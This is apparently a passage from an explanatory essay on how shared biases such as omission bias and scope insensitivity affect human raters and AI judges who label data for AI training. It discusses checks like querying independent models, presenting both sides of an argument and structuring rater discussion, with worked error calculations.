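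Real AI judges sometimes come close to this situation. Yang and colleagues tested judges on LLMBar, which includes pairs of answers designed to mislead them. Later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so agreement was almost no evidence that the choice was right. On another dataset, of text relevance ratings, support was about 17 percentage points higher for correct labels, so repeated judgments can be informative on some tasks.

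To resolve the uncertainty, the checker needs a source that the bias affects differently. In one experiment, AI judges assessed a claim about when *The Hobbit* was published after reading a background note with the wrong date. The note led two of them to support the wrong label. JABER estimated that this label was 76% likely to be right, but still queried a model from another company, which had not seen the note. That model looked up the evidence and restored the correct label.

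JABER made no errors on the 40 claims in this experiment, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. The difference is small, and the researchers had created the shared bias themselves. They also set up their model using claims with known answers, which a developer would not have for disputed moral questions.

Omission bias would be harder to avoid than a misleading note. AI models learn from human writing and often from human preferences, and Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in chatbots than in people. Several AI judges could therefore agree with one another and with human raters because they all share the bias.

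Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting methods that replace raters' preferences with written rules or oversight by AI models. A rule could tell AI judges to treat harm from acting and harm from not acting equally. This might well reduce the leaning, but the people who wrote the rule would have settled the moral question themselves.

People with a different leaning may be a better check than more AI judges. The Mayan villagers in Abarbanell and Hauser's study showed no omission bias. If they and American online workers both opposed a particular vaccine, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement between two groups of online workers. If the groups disagreed, the developer would learn that the leaning is not universal, but not which group is right.

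### Asking raters different questions

All these methods try to correct labels that raters have already given. A developer can also change the task so that raters make fewer errors.

Rewording a question can reveal that its wording influences people's answers, but averaging the results may not remove that influence. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, averaging over the two wordings would give 47% support for the certain plan, but support might differ among people who understood both descriptions. Researchers would learn more by showing each rater both versions, pointing out that they describe the same outcome, and asking for a single answer.

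The strongest evidence that reflection can reduce omission bias is Baron's experiment, in which a Golden Rule argument largely eliminated the bias in vaccination decisions. Having time to think seems to matter less than what people think about. Many of Spranca and colleagues' subjects still distinguished between acts and omissions after writing down their reasons, and wording still affected philosophers who were asked to pause.

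But Baron's subjects heard only one side of the debate. A developer could present both Baron's argument and Quinn's to every rater, in random order. If the average final rating was about 70 in either order, that would be good evidence of a considered view. If it was 75 when Baron's argument came last and 55 when Quinn's did, the raters would mostly be following whichever argument they heard last.

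Side-by-side choices reduce scope insensitivity but can hide how much more raters value the larger rescue, so a developer could also ask for explicit trade-offs. Raters could also approve a general rule, such as counting every life equally, for a system to apply to each case. Most of Bartels's participants accepted a similar principle on reflection. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of earlier questions can influence which principles people endorse, so a general rule can also be biased.

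If raters add one point each time the number of lives is multiplied by ten, a developer who wants every life to count equally could reverse the pattern by treating each extra point as a tenfold increase in value. This correction greatly magnifies other errors. A rating that is one point too high by chance would overstate the value tenfold. Averaging reduces these chance errors. If individual errors have a spread of one point, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a typical error of 0.1 points, which changes the value by about 26%. But averaging would not remove a shared preference for moving stories. If raters add 4 points for a moving story, the correction would multiply that rescue's value by 10,000.

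Discussion could help raters notice facts or arguments they had missed, but it also makes their errors less independent. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the discussion weakens the shared bias. In the original vaccine example, 100 independent raters with a bias of −10 and a spread of 20 had a typical error of 10.2 points. If they discussed the question in 20 separate groups of five, and errors within each group then had a correlation of 0.5, noise would contribute 12 to the mean squared error instead of 4.

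| Effect of discussion on the shared bias | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | −5 | 6.1 |
| Leaves it unchanged | −10 | 10.6 |
| Strengthens it by half | −15 | 15.4 |

Losing independence matters little here compared with the change in bias. In Simoiu and colleagues' study, the crowd became less accurate when people saw its current answer, which is some reason for caution, but those people saw only answers, not the reasons for them. To keep the possible benefit of discussion without the herding, a developer could have raters record a private judgment, exchange reasons without revealing their ratings, and then judge again privately. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how far the discussion moved the average and in which direction.
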